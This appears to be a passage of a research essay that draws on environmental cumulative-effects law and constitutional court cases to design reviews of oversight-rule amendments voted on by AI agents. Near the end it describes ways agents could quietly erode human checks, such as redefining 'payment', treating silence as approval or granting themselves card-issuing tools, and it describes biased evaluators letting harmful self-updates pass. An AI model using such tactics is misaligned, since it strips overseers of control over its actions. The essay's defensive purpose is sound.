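Duinker and Greig concluded in 2006 that cumulative-effects assessment in Canada had not lived up to its promise, and they listed six problems with it. *Looking Up, Down, and Sideways* (Sinclair, Doelle and Duinker, 2017) helps to explain how several of these problems arise.

Cumulative-effects reviews have been weak partly because assessors work project by project. A company that wants to dig a quarry can study its own quarry, but it may have no access to a neighbour's data and has no stake in the neighbour's effects. According to Sinclair and colleagues, assessments have generally failed when the applicant has to look beyond its own project's effects to everything else that affects the same fish or forest. The same would happen if the agent that proposed an amendment also had to work out its cumulative effect. The problem is easier to fix for rules,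 because the earlier amendments are all in writing and a permanent reviewer can keep a running record of them.

Duinker and Greig also criticised assessors for concentrating on getting a project approved instead of keeping the environment in good condition. An applicant with that aim has good reason to treat cumulative effects as a formality. Sinclair and colleagues say the usual result is a short, separate chapter concluding that any cumulative effects will be insignificant. They give a quarry in Nova Scotia and a mine in Ontario as examples, though they accept that a few assessments have done better. The same problem seems very likely to arise with agents. If an amendment would save an hour per invoice, a review that delays it will look like an obstacle, and the easiest way to get past it is to write a paragraph saying that the total effect is small.

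Assessors also split a project's own effects from its cumulative ones, and the separate chapter is part of that problem. They commonly ask first whether the project's own effect is significant, and drop it if it isn't. The paper mill's assessor could have overlooked the other four withdrawals this way. Under the Canadian guidance described earlier, assessors are now supposed to avoid this. A community of agents would recreate the problem if it didn't record "minor" or "technical" amendments in the ledger.

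Poor knowledge of ecological thresholds has weakened environmental reviews, but it is only partly a problem for oversight rules. Reviewers who don't know how much forest a caribou herd needs can't tell which logging permit would take too much. For oversight rules, people can choose a loss limit without discovering a natural threshold, and they can use drills to measure some thresholds directly, such as how quickly someone must stop an agent before it empties an account. It is much harder to find out how far audits can weaken before agents or their operators start to exploit the gaps.

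Practitioners have also interpreted "cumulative effect" too narrowly. Sinclair and colleagues write that assessors who take up the subject tend to leave it as quickly as they can, and a narrow interpretation lets them do so. A reviewer of rules might make the same mistake by adding up the separate effects of three weakened checks, which gave half the true figure in the earlier example. The founders could guard against this by writing a definition and a worked example into the rules.

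The last of the six problems is how assessors handle future development. If they count only projects that are nearly certain, each assessment leaves out most of what will follow. Reviewers of rules can read the amendments already on the agenda, but they cannot list those that agents will think of next year. Sinclair and colleagues recommend testing several possible futures instead of predicting one. For example, a reviewer could ask how much oversight would remain if the next ten amendments resembled this one. Ten successive 3% cuts would leave about 74% of current oversight, not counting the cut now under review.

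### Whether practice has improved

Thirteen years after that criticism, Blakley and Russell examined 171 academic papers published between 2008 and 2018 and found that the basic concept was still not well understood. Practitioners in many regions still needed guidance from legislators and regulators. Brazil had required cumulative assessment since 1986 and Mexico since 1988, so a legal duty alone had evidently not solved the problem.

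They did find signs of progress in assessments that cover a whole region or a government policy instead of a single project. They suggest that these assessments have been more innovative because they usually take place outside the permit process, which gives assessors more freedom to design the work. Their review may understate progress elsewhere because it covers only papers in English and, as they point out, good practical work often appears in government and technical reports that academic searches miss.

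More recent evidence is thin. CMS (2025), a paper from the treaty body for migratory species, still describes many competing definitions of cumulative effects, although it also says a growing number of studies show why assessors cannot treat effects in isolation. Some governments have not had to consider cumulative effects. In Australia, opponents of a mine in Tasmanian devil habitat argued that the environment minister should have considered its effects together with those of logging and neighbouring mines. They lost because the court found no requirement to do so, according to the University of Melbourne's *We must assess 'cumulative impacts' to protect nature from death by a thousand cuts*. The article adds that very few farmers seek approval for land clearing, even though many small clearings together are a major threat to koalas.

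The concept has spread to more laws and more research, but it is hard to tell how much difference that has made to rivers and forests. None of this evidence measures whether a typical assessment protects more today than it did in 2006.

### Four thousand opinions on endangered species

Better evidence on how often reviewers object comes from *Critical Habitat and the Challenge of Regulating Small Harms* (Owen 2013), which compiled more than 4,000 biological opinions on US federal projects. The opinions came from the National Marine Fisheries Service, whose salmon opinion the Ninth Circuit rejected, and the Fish and Wildlife Service, which covers land and freshwater species.

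The Endangered Species Act forbids federal projects to jeopardise a species or to harm its "critical habitat", the places officials have designated as essential to it. The habitat rule matters most for small harms, because one new road will rarely threaten a whole species but can clearly damage the habitat it crosses. Owen reads the Act as forbidding such damage, however slight.

| | Fisheries service | Wildlife service | Wildlife service without Utah |
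|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions | 2,962 | 1,085 | 786 |
| Found jeopardy | 0.54% | 7.2% | 2.4% |
| Found harmful habitat change, where officials had designated habitat | 0.64% | 6.7% | 0.67% |
| Found harmful habitat change without jeopardy | None | None | None |

Utah accounts for most of the difference that makes the wildlife service seem much stricter. Owen's percentages imply that about a fifth of the 299 Utah opinions found jeopardy, which would be roughly three-quarters of all the service's jeopardy findings. Projects in Utah may have been more harmful, or reviewers there may have been tougher.

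In all those opinions, neither agency used the habitat rule to object to a project unless it also threatened the species' survival, so the rule that should have caught small harms added nothing to the formal results.

Owen then read 138 opinions closely. He had chosen them to compare similar species with and without critical habitat, so they are not a random sample. Of the 83 that concerned designated habitat, about 31 (37%) predicted that the habitat would get worse. None found a violation. Reviewers described every negative alteration as minor, which Owen found convincing in only some cases.

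He attributes this mainly to the conditions the reviewers worked under. The agencies had no regulation or guidance defining how much damage was acceptable, so each field office set its own limit case by case. Under the agencies' handbook, biologists were to leave out future federal projects that would need their own review. A biologist judging one road therefore could not count the next five, even if she knew about them.

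Staff were also overloaded. One biologist told Owen that they were "barely keeping our heads above water", and another explained that anyone who wrote an objection would have to defend it and come up with an alternative. Approving a small harm with conditions was therefore far less trouble than objecting to it. Owen thought that Congress was unlikely to pay for more reviewers and that stricter enforcement would almost certainly provoke a political backlash.

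The agencies also lost track of harm they had already allowed. *Same law, diverging practice* compares the two agencies' consultations with the requirements in their own handbook. The fisheries service did better overall, but reviewers at both agencies often failed to account for effects they had previously authorised, and this failure was especially severe at the wildlife service. Without a record of those effects, a reviewer cannot tell how much harm a species has already suffered.

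### Changing projects instead of refusing them

Reviewers who almost never reject a project may still do a lot to protect species. Of the 138 opinions that Owen read, 96% imposed measures to limit harm to the animals. Biologists told him that they also routinely asked agencies to modify projects early on, and that the final opinions did not record these requests. He concluded that the two services obtained changes to nearly every project they reviewed, and that species were much better protected than they would have been without the Act.

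This bargaining may partly explain why refusals are rare. Applicants may make a project less harmful before the final opinion when reviewers would have rejected the original, and some may never propose their most harmful ideas because they expect an objection. Owen still doubted that the changes were enough in total, because reviewers kept accepting further small losses of habitat.

The wildlife service's own records show that objections later became rare. Malcom and Li (2015) analysed its reviews from 2008 to 2015 in *Data contradict common perceptions about a controversial provision of the US Endangered Species Act*. Their main figures, as reported in Endangered Species Law and Policy's *Widely divergent views of section 7 consultation described in PNAS articles*, were 81,461 informal reviews, 6,829 formal ones and only two findings of jeopardy. The median formal review took 62 days and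 the median informal one 13.

Malcom and Li worked for Defenders of Wildlife, a conservation group, which announced that the service had not stopped any of these 88,000 projects. The group used the figures to rebut the claim that the Act blocks development. But it also noted that jeopardy findings had been more common in earlier decades. In Mongabay's *Researchers just proved that attacks on the Endangered Species Act are not based on reality* (2015), Li asked why the service had "virtually ceased" making them. A published reply, *Analysis of data on endangered species consultations reveals nothing regarding their economic impacts*, disputes what such data can show about costs. A count of approvals omits what applicants spent changing their projects. It also omits how many animals those changes saved, so it can't settle whether the reviews worked.

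The same uncertainty would apply to a reviewer of oversight rules. Suppose she bargains each of the twenty amendments in the earlier example down from a 3% cut to a 1% cut. About 82% of the original oversight then remains instead of 54%, but the total loss is still well past the 10% limit. Her refusal rate would be zero whether she bargained hard or approved everything unread, so anyone who wants to know whether her reviews are working should measure how much oversight remains.

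### When the total is already past the limit

A limit on total losses is easy to apply until losses exceed it. It is less obvious what reviewers should do after that. A species close to extinction may already be past its limit, and a community of agents could pass its own without a single improper vote, for example because experienced approvers left.

Suppose the limit on total loss of oversight is 10%, the loss has already reached 14%, and a new amendment would add 0.2 percentage points. Its supporters can call this negligible because it would be only about 1.4% of the total. But by this measure, each further cut becomes easier to justify as more oversight is lost. The same 0.2 points would be nearly 4% of the total if the earlier loss were 5%, but only 0.4% if it were 50%.

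The opposite answer is to forbid any further loss. Owen reads the habitat rule this way, and the Ninth Circuit's salmon ruling similarly barred agencies from adding to the danger once a species was in jeopardy. This answer is clear and doesn't reward a community for having let oversight decline, but it can block things people badly need. One of Owen's examples is a small repair that would keep an important road open but unavoidably harm a little habitat.

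Owen expects most biologists in this position to let the repair go ahead and overlook the harm. He also thinks judges facing such an inflexible rule are tempted to invent exemptions for tiny harms, though Congress wrote none. An absolute ban could therefore be as lenient in practice as a rule that allows negligible harms, but less openly so.

His alternative is to let the project proceed if its owner pays for an improvement elsewhere, such as removing a dam or restoring a wetland on the same river. Only a handful of the 138 opinions mentioned anything like this. For oversight rules, the 0.2-point cut could pass if its supporters combined it with a change that restored 0.5 points, which would reduce the total loss from 14% to 13.7%.

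Owen acknowledges that existing offset schemes have drawn extensive criticism and need careful design. In a community of agents, an offsetting improvement should at least restore the same oversight function that was cut, since better logs do not replace the ability to stop an agent. It should also be working before the cut takes effect, because a promised improvement may never arrive. With those conditions, the best of the three answers seems to be forbidding further losses unless an offset more than makes up for them. This leaves room for urgent changes and moves the total back toward the limit.

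### The Blueberry River case

The Blueberry River First Nations have rights to hunt, fish and trap across a large part of northeastern British Columbia under Treaty 8, an agreement with the Crown. Forestry, oil and gas companies had been working there for decades. Giltrow (2022), who represented the community in court, writes in *Court Remedy Enables Reconciliation* that the community had warned the government about the accumulating damage for more than 20 years. It finally sued the province over the combined effect of everything officials had permitted.

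In *Yahey v. British Columbia* (2021), Justice Emily Burke of the Supreme Court of British Columbia ruled that the province had broken the treaty because so much land had gone to industry that the community could no longer meaningfully exercise its rights. It was the first time a Canadian court had found a treaty infringement in the cumulative effects of many policies and projects instead of one project, according to Terry, Fortier and colleagues (2021), in *B.C. Supreme Court rules that cumulative effects of industrial development infringed treaty rights*.

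Olszynski (2024), in *What a Ground-breaking Legal Victory Means for Regional Assessment in Canada*, highlights the judgment's findings about how officials worked. One body granted companies oil and gas rights, and another issued permits for their operations. Officials at each believed the other was paying more attention to treaty rights and cumulative effects than it was. The judge said this left "a gap through which Blueberry's rights have fallen". In forestry, the responsible officials lacked the authority to manage cumulative effects, and logging companies had much of the power to decide which areas to cut and when.

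The province had the information it needed to see the total disturbance, but separate departments held different parts of it. Anyone counting the region's roads would have had to search several datasets, without knowing whether any were missing or whether some roads appeared twice. The province and several First Nations eventually combined the records into one map of wells, roads, logged areas and other disturbances.

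For the court case, a technician used the map to calculate how much of Blueberry's claimed territory of about 4 million hectares lay near a disturbance. The result was 85% within 250 metres and 91% within 500 metres.

These figures include a 250-metre margin on each side of a road, so one kilometre of narrow road counts for about 50 hectares, and industry had actually cleared less than 85% of the land. But animals may avoid land near a road or well, and the 85% figure was beyond the scientific thresholds for caribou recovery. Officials dealt with the permits separately, so nobody had to approve that total.

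The province had been developing a framework for cumulative effects, but the judge found "inordinate delay" in the work. Officials were not using the reports already completed, and permitting continued in the meantime. West Coast Environmental Law (2021) describes the province's approach as fragmented, unaccountable, unenforceable and slow.

The court ordered the province to stop authorising activities that unjustifiably infringed the community's rights. It also ordered the parties to negotiate timely, enforceable mechanisms for managing cumulative effects, as MLT Aikins' *Blueberry River First Nation Wins Treaty Rights Case* notes. These orders, which Hamilton and Ettinger (2021) also describe in *Blueberry River First Nation and the Piecemeal Infringement of Treaty 8*, left the parties to design the new system themselves. According to McCarthy Tétrault's *BC Supreme Court Rules Cumulative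 Effects of Industrial Development Infringe Treaty Rights*, the ruling left existing approvals in force, and the judge suspended the ban on new infringing ones for six months.

The province and the community later agreed on a new regulatory system. A March 2023 commentary listed in vLex's *Yahey v. British Columbia* describes agreements with Blueberry River and other First Nations that reopened land to development while minimising new disturbance. This is a significant change, but limiting new disturbance does not remove existing roads and wells.

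Olszynski believes from his own experience that the judge's criticisms apply to most resource regulation in Canada, though he calls this view anecdotal. The community's treaty rights also have constitutional protection, so it could ask a court to judge the combined effect of the permits even when each had gone through the normal procedure. Most people harmed by many small decisions lack this advantage. In a community of agents, the humans who depend on oversight would need a similar right to challenge the combined effect of valid amendments.

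### Conditions for a stronger review

A review is likely to be stronger when someone has set the limit before individual proposals arrive. Owen's main example is US planning for areas where the air is dirtier than national standards allow. A state must prepare a plan covering all sources of the pollution, and regulators may approve it only if simulations predict that the area will meet the standard. Planners can still exempt small sources, but if the exemptions are too generous, the simulation will show that the plan fails, and they will have to make up the difference elsewhere.

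Setting a limit on the total has a mixed record. Some critics call it a failure because many areas still do not meet the standards, while some regulators think it has worked reasonably well. Owen reports that planners in one case made questionable adjustments to their assumptions, which suggests that a limit can fail if the people it restricts also control the calculation.

*Novel data show expert wildlife agencies are important to endangered species protection* examines reviews by the fisheries service between 2000 and 2017. In more than a fifth of them, the agency behind a project had judged its effects differently from the expert reviewers, in a way that could have given a species too little or too much protection. The study assumes the experts were correct and could not test what happened to the animals. Even so, the finding is a good reason not to let the people who propose an amendment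 certify its effects.

Independent reviewers also need complete information and enough time to use it. Sinclair and colleagues want the law to require government agencies to supply information on other activities, since applicants cannot be expected to know it. They also want assessors to presume that every effect is cumulative unless someone convincingly shows otherwise. In a review of rules, this presumption would shift the burden of proof from overloaded reviewers to an amendment's supporters, who would have to show that it did not interact with earlier amendments.

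The Blueberry River case suggests another condition, that delay should not favour approval. While British Columbia worked on its framework, companies kept receiving permits, so officials could put off difficult decisions without slowing development. If amendments that reduce oversight had to wait until the ledger was up to date, the agents that wanted them would have a reason to help update it.

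## Have courts judged changes to rules by their combined effect?

Courts have sometimes judged a rule change by its combined effect with earlier changes, but that effect has rarely been their only reason for blocking one. These cases are a closer precedent for AI agents than environmental reviews are, because constitutions and election laws restrain people in power, who can often amend them. In the clearest case, Colombia's Constitutional Court let a president extend his time in office once, then refused to let him do it again.

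### One re-election, but not two

Colombia's 1991 constitution limited presidents to one four-year term. In 2004, during Álvaro Uribe's first term, Congress amended it to allow one re-election. According to a summary published by TEPJF, Mexico's federal electoral court, the amendment also included clauses to offset a sitting president's advantages in resources and media access. The Constitutional Court upheld the amendment in 2005 (C-1040/05), and Uribe won a second term in 2006. In 2009, Congress passed a law calling a referendum on a third term, but the court struck it down in February 2010 (C-141/10).

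Colombia's constitution allows the Constitutional Court to review amendments only for procedural faults. In 2003, however, the court reasoned that procedure includes whether a body has the power to make a particular change. It held that Congress may amend the constitution but not replace it with a different one. Boesten (2014), in *Between Democratic Security and Democratic Legality*, sets out the resulting test. The judges identify a core element of the constitution, find the provisions that express it, show why it matters to the whole, and decide whether the proposed change is compatible with it. They therefore use the 1991 text as a fixed baseline, but they assess the kind of change rather than its size.

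In 2005, the court found that allowing one re-election modified the presidential system without replacing it. It reasoned that the supervisory institutions kept all their powers and the president gained no new ones. It struck down only one clause, which would have let the Council of State, a judicial body, issue the election rules if Congress failed to (Aristizábal Botero 2010).

In 2010, the court paid more attention to who would hold those powers. The 1991 constitution had staggered the terms of senior officials so that a president would overlap only briefly with those he had helped choose. English extracts from the ruling, published by the human rights organisation CEJIL, describe how a president in office for twelve years could gain control of the bodies meant to check him, including the courts and the central bank, because he appointed their members or proposed the shortlists. His party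 might also dominate Congress through three elections.

Suppose a supervisory board has five members, and a president can replace two of them in each four-year term. The president will have chosen two members after one term, four after two, and all five after three. The board's legal powers stay the same throughout, so a reviewer who checked only those powers would find no loss. The example also suggests a criticism of the 2005 ruling, which allowed a second term, because the president gains a majority on this board during that term.

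In its 2010 ruling, the court counted the effect of the first amendment. It judged the full twelve years, four of which were possible only because of the 2004 change, against the way the 1991 constitution had coordinated the terms of office. It did not reconsider whether the first amendment was valid. The second amendment would have added four years, as the first had, but it failed because it would have brought the total to twelve, much as a fourth 3% cut would exceed a 10% limit on total losses.

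The law would probably have failed even without the argument about combined effect, because the court also found a series of procedural violations. Corte Constitucional's press release, *Comunicado No. 9* (2010), lists them. The campaign for the referendum had spent more than six times the legal maximum, and some individual contributions were almost thirty times the limit. Voters had signed a petition that would have let Uribe return only after a term out of office, but a Senate committee changed this to immediate re-election. The lower house also met for a special session at five past midnight, before the session had been officially announced. In the press release, the court bases its conclusion on these violations and counts the damage to checks and balances as a further defect.

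The first amendment also had procedural problems. Two members of Congress switched sides to save it in committee, and it later emerged that they had received improper promises. Boesten's interviews suggest that the court would have rejected the amendment if a criminal judgment had established this in time. Measuring later changes from a fixed baseline at least means that the effects of an amendment passed this way still count toward the total.

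In 2015 Colombia restored its original ban on re-election and made it harder to remove. Only a referendum started by citizens or a constitutional convention can now lift it. Versteeg and colleagues (2020), who studied how presidents evade term limits, found no court since 2000 other than Colombia's that had stopped a sitting head of state from extending his time in office by constitutional amendment.

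### Hungary's "Frankenstate"

Kim Lane Scheppele, a sociologist and legal scholar at Princeton, argues that lawful changes can combine into something unacceptable even when each looks normal. In *The rule of law and the Frankenstate* (2013), she called the result a Frankenstate, a state "composed from various perfectly reasonable pieces" that interact badly. She criticised the checklists that international bodies use to assess governments, because an assessor who considers one institution at a time may approve every item without noticing that the institutions no longer restrain anyone.

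Her main example was Hungary. In 2010, Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party and its ally won about 53% of the vote and two-thirds of the seats in the single-chamber parliament, enough to change the constitution without any other party. They enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 15, and changed the nomination rules so that the governing majority no longer needed the opposition's support. If they had only enlarged the court, the opposition would have had a say in filling the new seats, and if they had only changed the nomination rules, they would have had to wait for judges to leave. Together, the two changes let them choose four new judges at once.

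A new constitution took effect in 2012, and parliament passed its Fourth Amendment in March 2013. The amendment repealed the Constitutional Court's rulings from before the new constitution and wrote into the constitution several rules that the court had struck down. It also confirmed that the court could review future amendments only for procedural faults. The governing parties could therefore put a rule the court had rejected into the constitution, where the court could no longer review its content.

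The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, examined Hungary's Fourth Amendment in a June 2013 opinion. It criticised individual provisions and considered how they worked together. The Commission objected to the repeated use of the constitution to shield laws from review, and concluded that the amendment endangered the system of checks and balances. It connected this with Hungary's extensive use of laws that need a two-thirds vote to change, which let the current majority bind later ones. The opinion was advisory. Hungary withdrew some provisions later that year but kept the limit on reviewing amendments.

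The government replied, often fairly, that each of its disputed rules existed in other democracies. France's Constitutional Council, for example, held in 2003 that it had no power to review constitutional amendments. But a French amendment must pass both chambers of parliament in the same form, and then win either a referendum or three-fifths of the votes in a joint session. In Hungary, one alliance could pass an amendment alone in a single chamber. The same limit on judges therefore removed more protection in Hungary, where fewer other checks on amendments remained.

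The reply does expose a weakness in the argument, though. If critics can condemn any combination of ordinary rules without saying how the rules interact, a government has no way to comply. A reviewer should therefore be able to describe a specific failure, such as a way for the majority to pass a law that no independent body will examine. For agents, the equivalent is a planted harmful action that gets past all the checks in the amended rules.

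Orbán has since lost power in an election, which shows that Hungary's voters could still remove their government. The institutions may take longer to recover. ECPS's *Prof. Scheppele's Three Priorities for Hungary*, an interview published after the defeat, calls for reforming the Constitutional Court, restoring judicial checks and changing the election law.

### Must EU countries keep the protection they joined with?

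The EU's Court of Justice has adopted part of Scheppele's reasoning. In *A.K.* (2019), it considered a new disciplinary chamber of Poland's Supreme Court, which had unusual autonomy and consisted only of newly appointed judges. The court said that some features of the chamber might be unobjectionable individually but could still cast doubt on its independence when taken together and in light of how Poland had introduced them. It left the Polish court that had referred the case to decide whether they did.

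*A.K.* concerned the combined effect of rules at one moment. The court addressed changes over time in *Repubblika* (C-896/19, 2021), a case brought by a Maltese civil society group that objected to the prime minister's power over judicial appointments. The court held that a member state may not amend its laws in a way that reduces its protection of the rule of law. But it found Malta's rules acceptable, partly because a 2016 reform had introduced an independent committee to assess candidates.

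It is less clear what counts as a reduction. Suppose a country joins the EU with judicial independence at 60 on some scale, raises it to 80, and now proposes to cut it to 70. The court would find a reduction if it compared the proposal with the current level, but a gain if it used the level at accession.

*Repubblika* gives some support to both readings. The court based the duty on the values that countries commit themselves to when they join, and it compared Malta's reform with the rules in force at accession in 2004. But its general statement forbids amendments that bring about a reduction, which seems most naturally to mean a reduction from the law just before the amendment. The court did not settle the question because it did not need to. Malta's appointment rules just before the 2016 reform were essentially the ones it had joined with, so the reform was an improvement on either reading.

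If the current level is the reference point, the baseline should only move up, because *Repubblika* allows no reduction. But judges might overlook a small reduction or decide that it does not matter, and the next case would then start from the lower level.

### Voting changes that needed permission

The United States used a moving baseline for almost fifty years to review changes to voting rules. Under section 5 of the Voting Rights Act of 1965, certain states and local governments, mostly in the South, needed federal approval, called preclearance, before changing how people voted. They had to convince the attorney general or a federal court in Washington that a change had neither the purpose nor the effect of discriminating by race.

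In *Beer v. United States* (1976), the Supreme Court compared New Orleans's new map of five council districts with the map it replaced. Black residents made up about 45% of the city's population, but under the old map they were not a majority of the registered voters in any district. Under the new map, they were a majority in one. The Court held that section 5 of the Voting Rights Act prevented changes that would leave minority voters worse off than before, so it allowed the new map. It did not review the council's two citywide seats, which also disadvantaged Black voters but predated the Act.

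Each new rule was compared with the last practice that was legally enforceable, so a county could not introduce a discriminatory rule without permission, use it for several years and then present it as the baseline. A community of agents should likewise exclude from the baseline any amendment that was required to go to the outside approver but did not.

The Justice Department used Section 5 to block many harmful changes. In 2001, the white mayor and council of Kilmichael, Mississippi, cancelled an election after an unusual number of Black candidates had entered it. The department refused to approve the cancellation, and when the town eventually voted, it elected its first Black mayor. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg later wrote that the department had blocked more than 700 changes as discriminatory between 1982 and 2006. But according to Chief Justice John Roberts, the share of proposed changes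 that the attorney general objected to fell from 14.2% in the first decade to 0.16% in the decade before Congress renewed the Act in 2006. As with the endangered species reviews, refusals may have been rare partly because the review deterred harmful proposals.

The method missed discrimination that was already in place. In 2000, the Supreme Court considered a school board in Bossier Parish, Louisiana, that had never had a majority-Black district and adopted a new map without one. The court held that section 5 did not block such a plan, even if the board meant to discriminate, as long as it did not intend to make matters worse. Congress overturned that interpretation in 2006 but kept the basic comparison. An AI community that started with poor oversight would have the same problem under any rule that only forbids further losses.

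Preclearance stopped operating in June 2013, when the Supreme Court decided *Shelby County v. Holder* by five votes to four. The majority struck down the formula that determined which places needed permission, because it still relied on data from the 1960s and early 1970s. The Court left section 5 itself in place, but Congress has not replaced the formula, so the section applies to almost nobody.

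In the summer of 2013, North Carolina passed a law that required photo identification, shortened early voting, and ended both same-day registration and the counting of ballots cast in the wrong precinct. These changes can worsen each other's effects. For example, someone who would have voted during the week cut from early voting may vote on election day instead, and her ballot will no longer count if she goes to the wrong precinct. In 2014, a federal appeals court criticised a lower court for examining the parts separately and failing to consider "their cumulative effect". In 2016, the appeals court struck down the main provisions because it found that legislators had intended to discriminate.

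Looking at the whole system can also lead courts to uphold a restrictive rule. In *Brnovich v. Democratic National Committee* (2021), the Supreme Court told judges to consider all the ways a state lets people vote when they assess the burden of one restriction. This is reasonable if the other ways remain available. But if courts uphold each restriction because alternatives exist, a state could gradually remove the alternatives too. The reviewers in the three-checks example made the same mistake.

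### Why some of these reviewers could say no

Officials are often free to ignore environmental reviewers' advice. Some constitutional reviewers had much more power, and the differences between them help explain what they achieved.

| Reviewer | What started the review | When it took place | Could it stop the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia's Constitutional Court, on the 2009 law | Automatic for a law calling a referendum | Before the vote | Yes |
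| Venice Commission | A request for an opinion | After the Fourth Amendment passed | No |
| EU Court of Justice | A question from a national court, or a lawsuit | Usually after the rules take effect | It can find a breach, which the state must then correct |
| Section 5 reviewers | A duty to submit every voting change | Before the change took effect | Yes |

The timing of review seems especially important. By the time the Venice Commission published its opinion, Hungary's Fourth Amendment was already in force and its supporters had nothing to gain from negotiating. By contrast, a Mississippi town that needed preclearance could not use its new rule until the rule was cleared. The town also had the burden of proof, so a lack of evidence delayed the change.

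The reviewers in Colombia and the United States also did not depend on the people proposing the change for their jobs. The Colombian court was partly judging a risk to that independence, since a third term would have given Uribe more influence over future judges. Boesten reports that the intelligence service had wiretapped judges during Uribe's second term, and that some of his interviewees considered this the most serious of the government's scandals. In 2010 the court therefore had evidence, which it had lacked in 2005, of how a longer presidency could work in practice.

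Constitutional reviewers also had a written baseline, which environmental assessors often lack. But Colombia's 1991 constitution does not say which of its provisions are essential, and the judges disagreed about whether they had any authority to decide.

### The objection from democracy

Uribe's approval ratings were above 60%, and his supporters argued that a sovereign people should be free to choose its president. His adviser José Obdulio Gaviria accepted formal legal limits on the majority, such as rules for holding a vote, but not limits on what the majority could choose. On this view, a court that blocks a referendum because of its effect on checks and balances puts the preferences of a few unelected judges above those of millions of voters.

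Humberto Sierra Porto, a judge on the court, made a more legal version of the objection in 2005. He agreed with the decision to allow one re-election but thought the court had no power to ask whether an amendment replaced the constitution, because the text limited the court to procedural review and gave no institution the authority to identify unwritten core principles. Critics have added that a court which invents such a power is itself replacing the constitution. In 2010, Sierra Porto was responsible for drafting the ruling against a third term. Two judges, Jorge Pretelt and Mauricio González, dissented from that ruling.

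The court's main answer was that Congress, and even voters in a referendum, act under powers that the constitution grants and can therefore limit, while the people as a whole keep an unlimited power to make a new constitution. Boesten concludes that, after the 2010 ruling, Colombians could still have allowed a third term through a constituent assembly, a body convened to make a new constitution. The court had required a more demanding and more open decision but had not ruled out a third term. Colectivo de Abogados (2009), a Colombian lawyers' organisation that opposed the referendum, went further, arguing in a brief to the court that the amendment personally benefited the sitting president and would make the system authoritarian.

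A majority vote also needs fair procedures to show what people want. A campaign that spends six times the legal limit, on a proposal that differs from the one people signed, is weak evidence of that. But this reply covers only the procedural faults. If the campaign had obeyed every rule, the judges would still have had to explain why eight years were acceptable and twelve were not, and the constitution contained no such line.

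A loss limit is less open to that part of the objection than the Colombian doctrine is, because people agree on the limit before anyone knows which amendment it will block. The approver then applies a limit that others chose, instead of having to work one out during a dispute.

The objection is also weaker when the voters are AI agents. Colombian voters were deciding who would govern them, whereas agents that vote to drop a human check are deciding how much protection other people will have, and those people usually have no vote. An outside approver who refuses the amendment may be the only person in the process who represents those people. But this depends on whom the approver answers to. If she works for a company that saves money whenever a check is removed, her role gives the people at risk no additional say.

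## How would such a review run in a community of AI agents?

In a cumulative-effects review among AI agents, software would probably test each proposed amendment together with all the earlier ones, people would check some of the tests, and any amendment that took the total loss past a limit would go to an approver outside the community. Nobody appears to have run such a review. The procedure below is pieced together from environmental assessment, nuclear regulation and experiments on self-modifying agents, and the numbers in its examples are invented.

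### The closest published proposal

No published proposal seems to apply a cumulative test to amendments that agents vote on. The closest is Lonkar's (2026) *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, which covers a single agent that rewrites its own prompts, memory, tools or workflows. Each change must improve at least one chosen objective by a set margin over the agent's current version. It must also keep every protected ability within a set tolerance of a reference version that stays fixed across changes. However many updates pass, their combined effect on each protected ability must therefore stay within that tolerance unless someone replaces the reference, and Lonkar requires a separate test for doing so.

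Some requirements, such as limits on an agent's tools, are pass or fail, and a high score elsewhere cannot make up for a failure. A change that passes everything goes through a trial with restricted traffic or permissions before it becomes permanent.

Lonkar tested the statistics in a simulation, without any real agents. Each of 3,000 simulated campaigns had ten proposed changes, and each change had an even chance of being helpful or harmful. Harmful changes lowered the true score by 0.10, and a change needed a gain of 0.05 to pass. When the evaluator overrated changes by 0.25, a harmful change seemed to raise the score by 0.15, and at least one passed in 2,997 campaigns. About three campaigns in 3,000 would contain no harmful changes by chance, so at least one probably passed in every campaign that had any. When Lonkar estimated the evaluator's bias on separate cases and corrected for it,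 no harmful changes passed.

This result is about arithmetic, but it matters for any community that lets software score amendments. The evaluator's bias did no damage at 0.10 because harmful changes appeared to make no difference. It became disastrous once it exceeded the gap between a harmful change's score and the pass mark.

### From proposal to ledger

Before the first vote, someone the agents cannot overrule stores the original rules, the test cases, the first measurements and working copies of the tools that agents and supervisors use. They also publish a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Reviewers need working copies of the tools because they will have to run the original arrangement again.

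The community then registers every change that could affect oversight, whatever its proposer calls it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists many ways an agent can change, including a new model, prompt, tool, memory, learned skill or subagent. Changes to definitions and defaults belong on the register too. Suppose a rule requires human approval for payments above $500. Without changing the rule, agents could redefine "payment" to exclude deposits, count a request as approved if nobody answers within an hour, or give themselves a tool that issues prepaid cards.

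The proposal form also matters. The prompt in *Internal vs. External* asked agents to explain why their amendment would improve outcomes, but not what it might make worse. A register could include fields for both, and for the oversight functions the amendment might affect.

Next, software assembles the complete rules as they would stand after the amendment. Some checks at this stage are easy to run. *VEPA* (2026) describes a system that admits an update only if the whole resulting policy is well formed and no two rules give opposite decisions about the same event. This check catches contradictions, but a consistent set of rules can still leave people with no control.

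*From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) defines a stricter check of whether the new policy allows anything that the old one did not. A moving baseline is harmless under this check because, if no version allows more than the one before it, the last cannot allow more than the first. A check that tolerates small losses lacks this protection, since twenty cuts of 3% each can pass and still add up to a large one. However, the stricter check covers only what agents may do, so cutting the notice period for amendments might pass it and still weaken oversight.

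Reviewers therefore also need to test the amended rules with planted harmful actions and drills, and compare the results with those from the first day. In Rehm's fishery, the test run gave each law's author a list of everything the law would change. A community could produce two such lists, one showing changes from the current rules and the other showing changes from the original rules, and print both on the ballot. An agent wrote the one-sentence summary of each law in the fishery, but for oversight rules, somebody with no stake in the result should write it.

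Asking the agents what an amendment would do is a poor substitute for testing it. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) kept the agents' task and objectives the same and changed only which agents bore the consequences. This moved a measure of the group's safety by 60 percentage points, but the agents' explanations did not distinguish the two situations. The group ran on Gemini 3 Pro, chosen because it reacted most sharply to the rules, so the usual effect may be much smaller.

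The result goes into the ledger as a new total for each function. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) proposes recording the decision, evidence and reason at the moment a system admits an action. Doing the same for amendments would stop agents from inventing a justification later. The ledger could also record objections that lost the vote, as *Living constitutions* (2026) suggests for disputed provisions in AI models' constitutions.

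If every total stays within its limit, the agents may pass the amendment themselves. Otherwise, the proposer can add an offset that restores the same function or take the amendment to the outside approver.

### Six amendments

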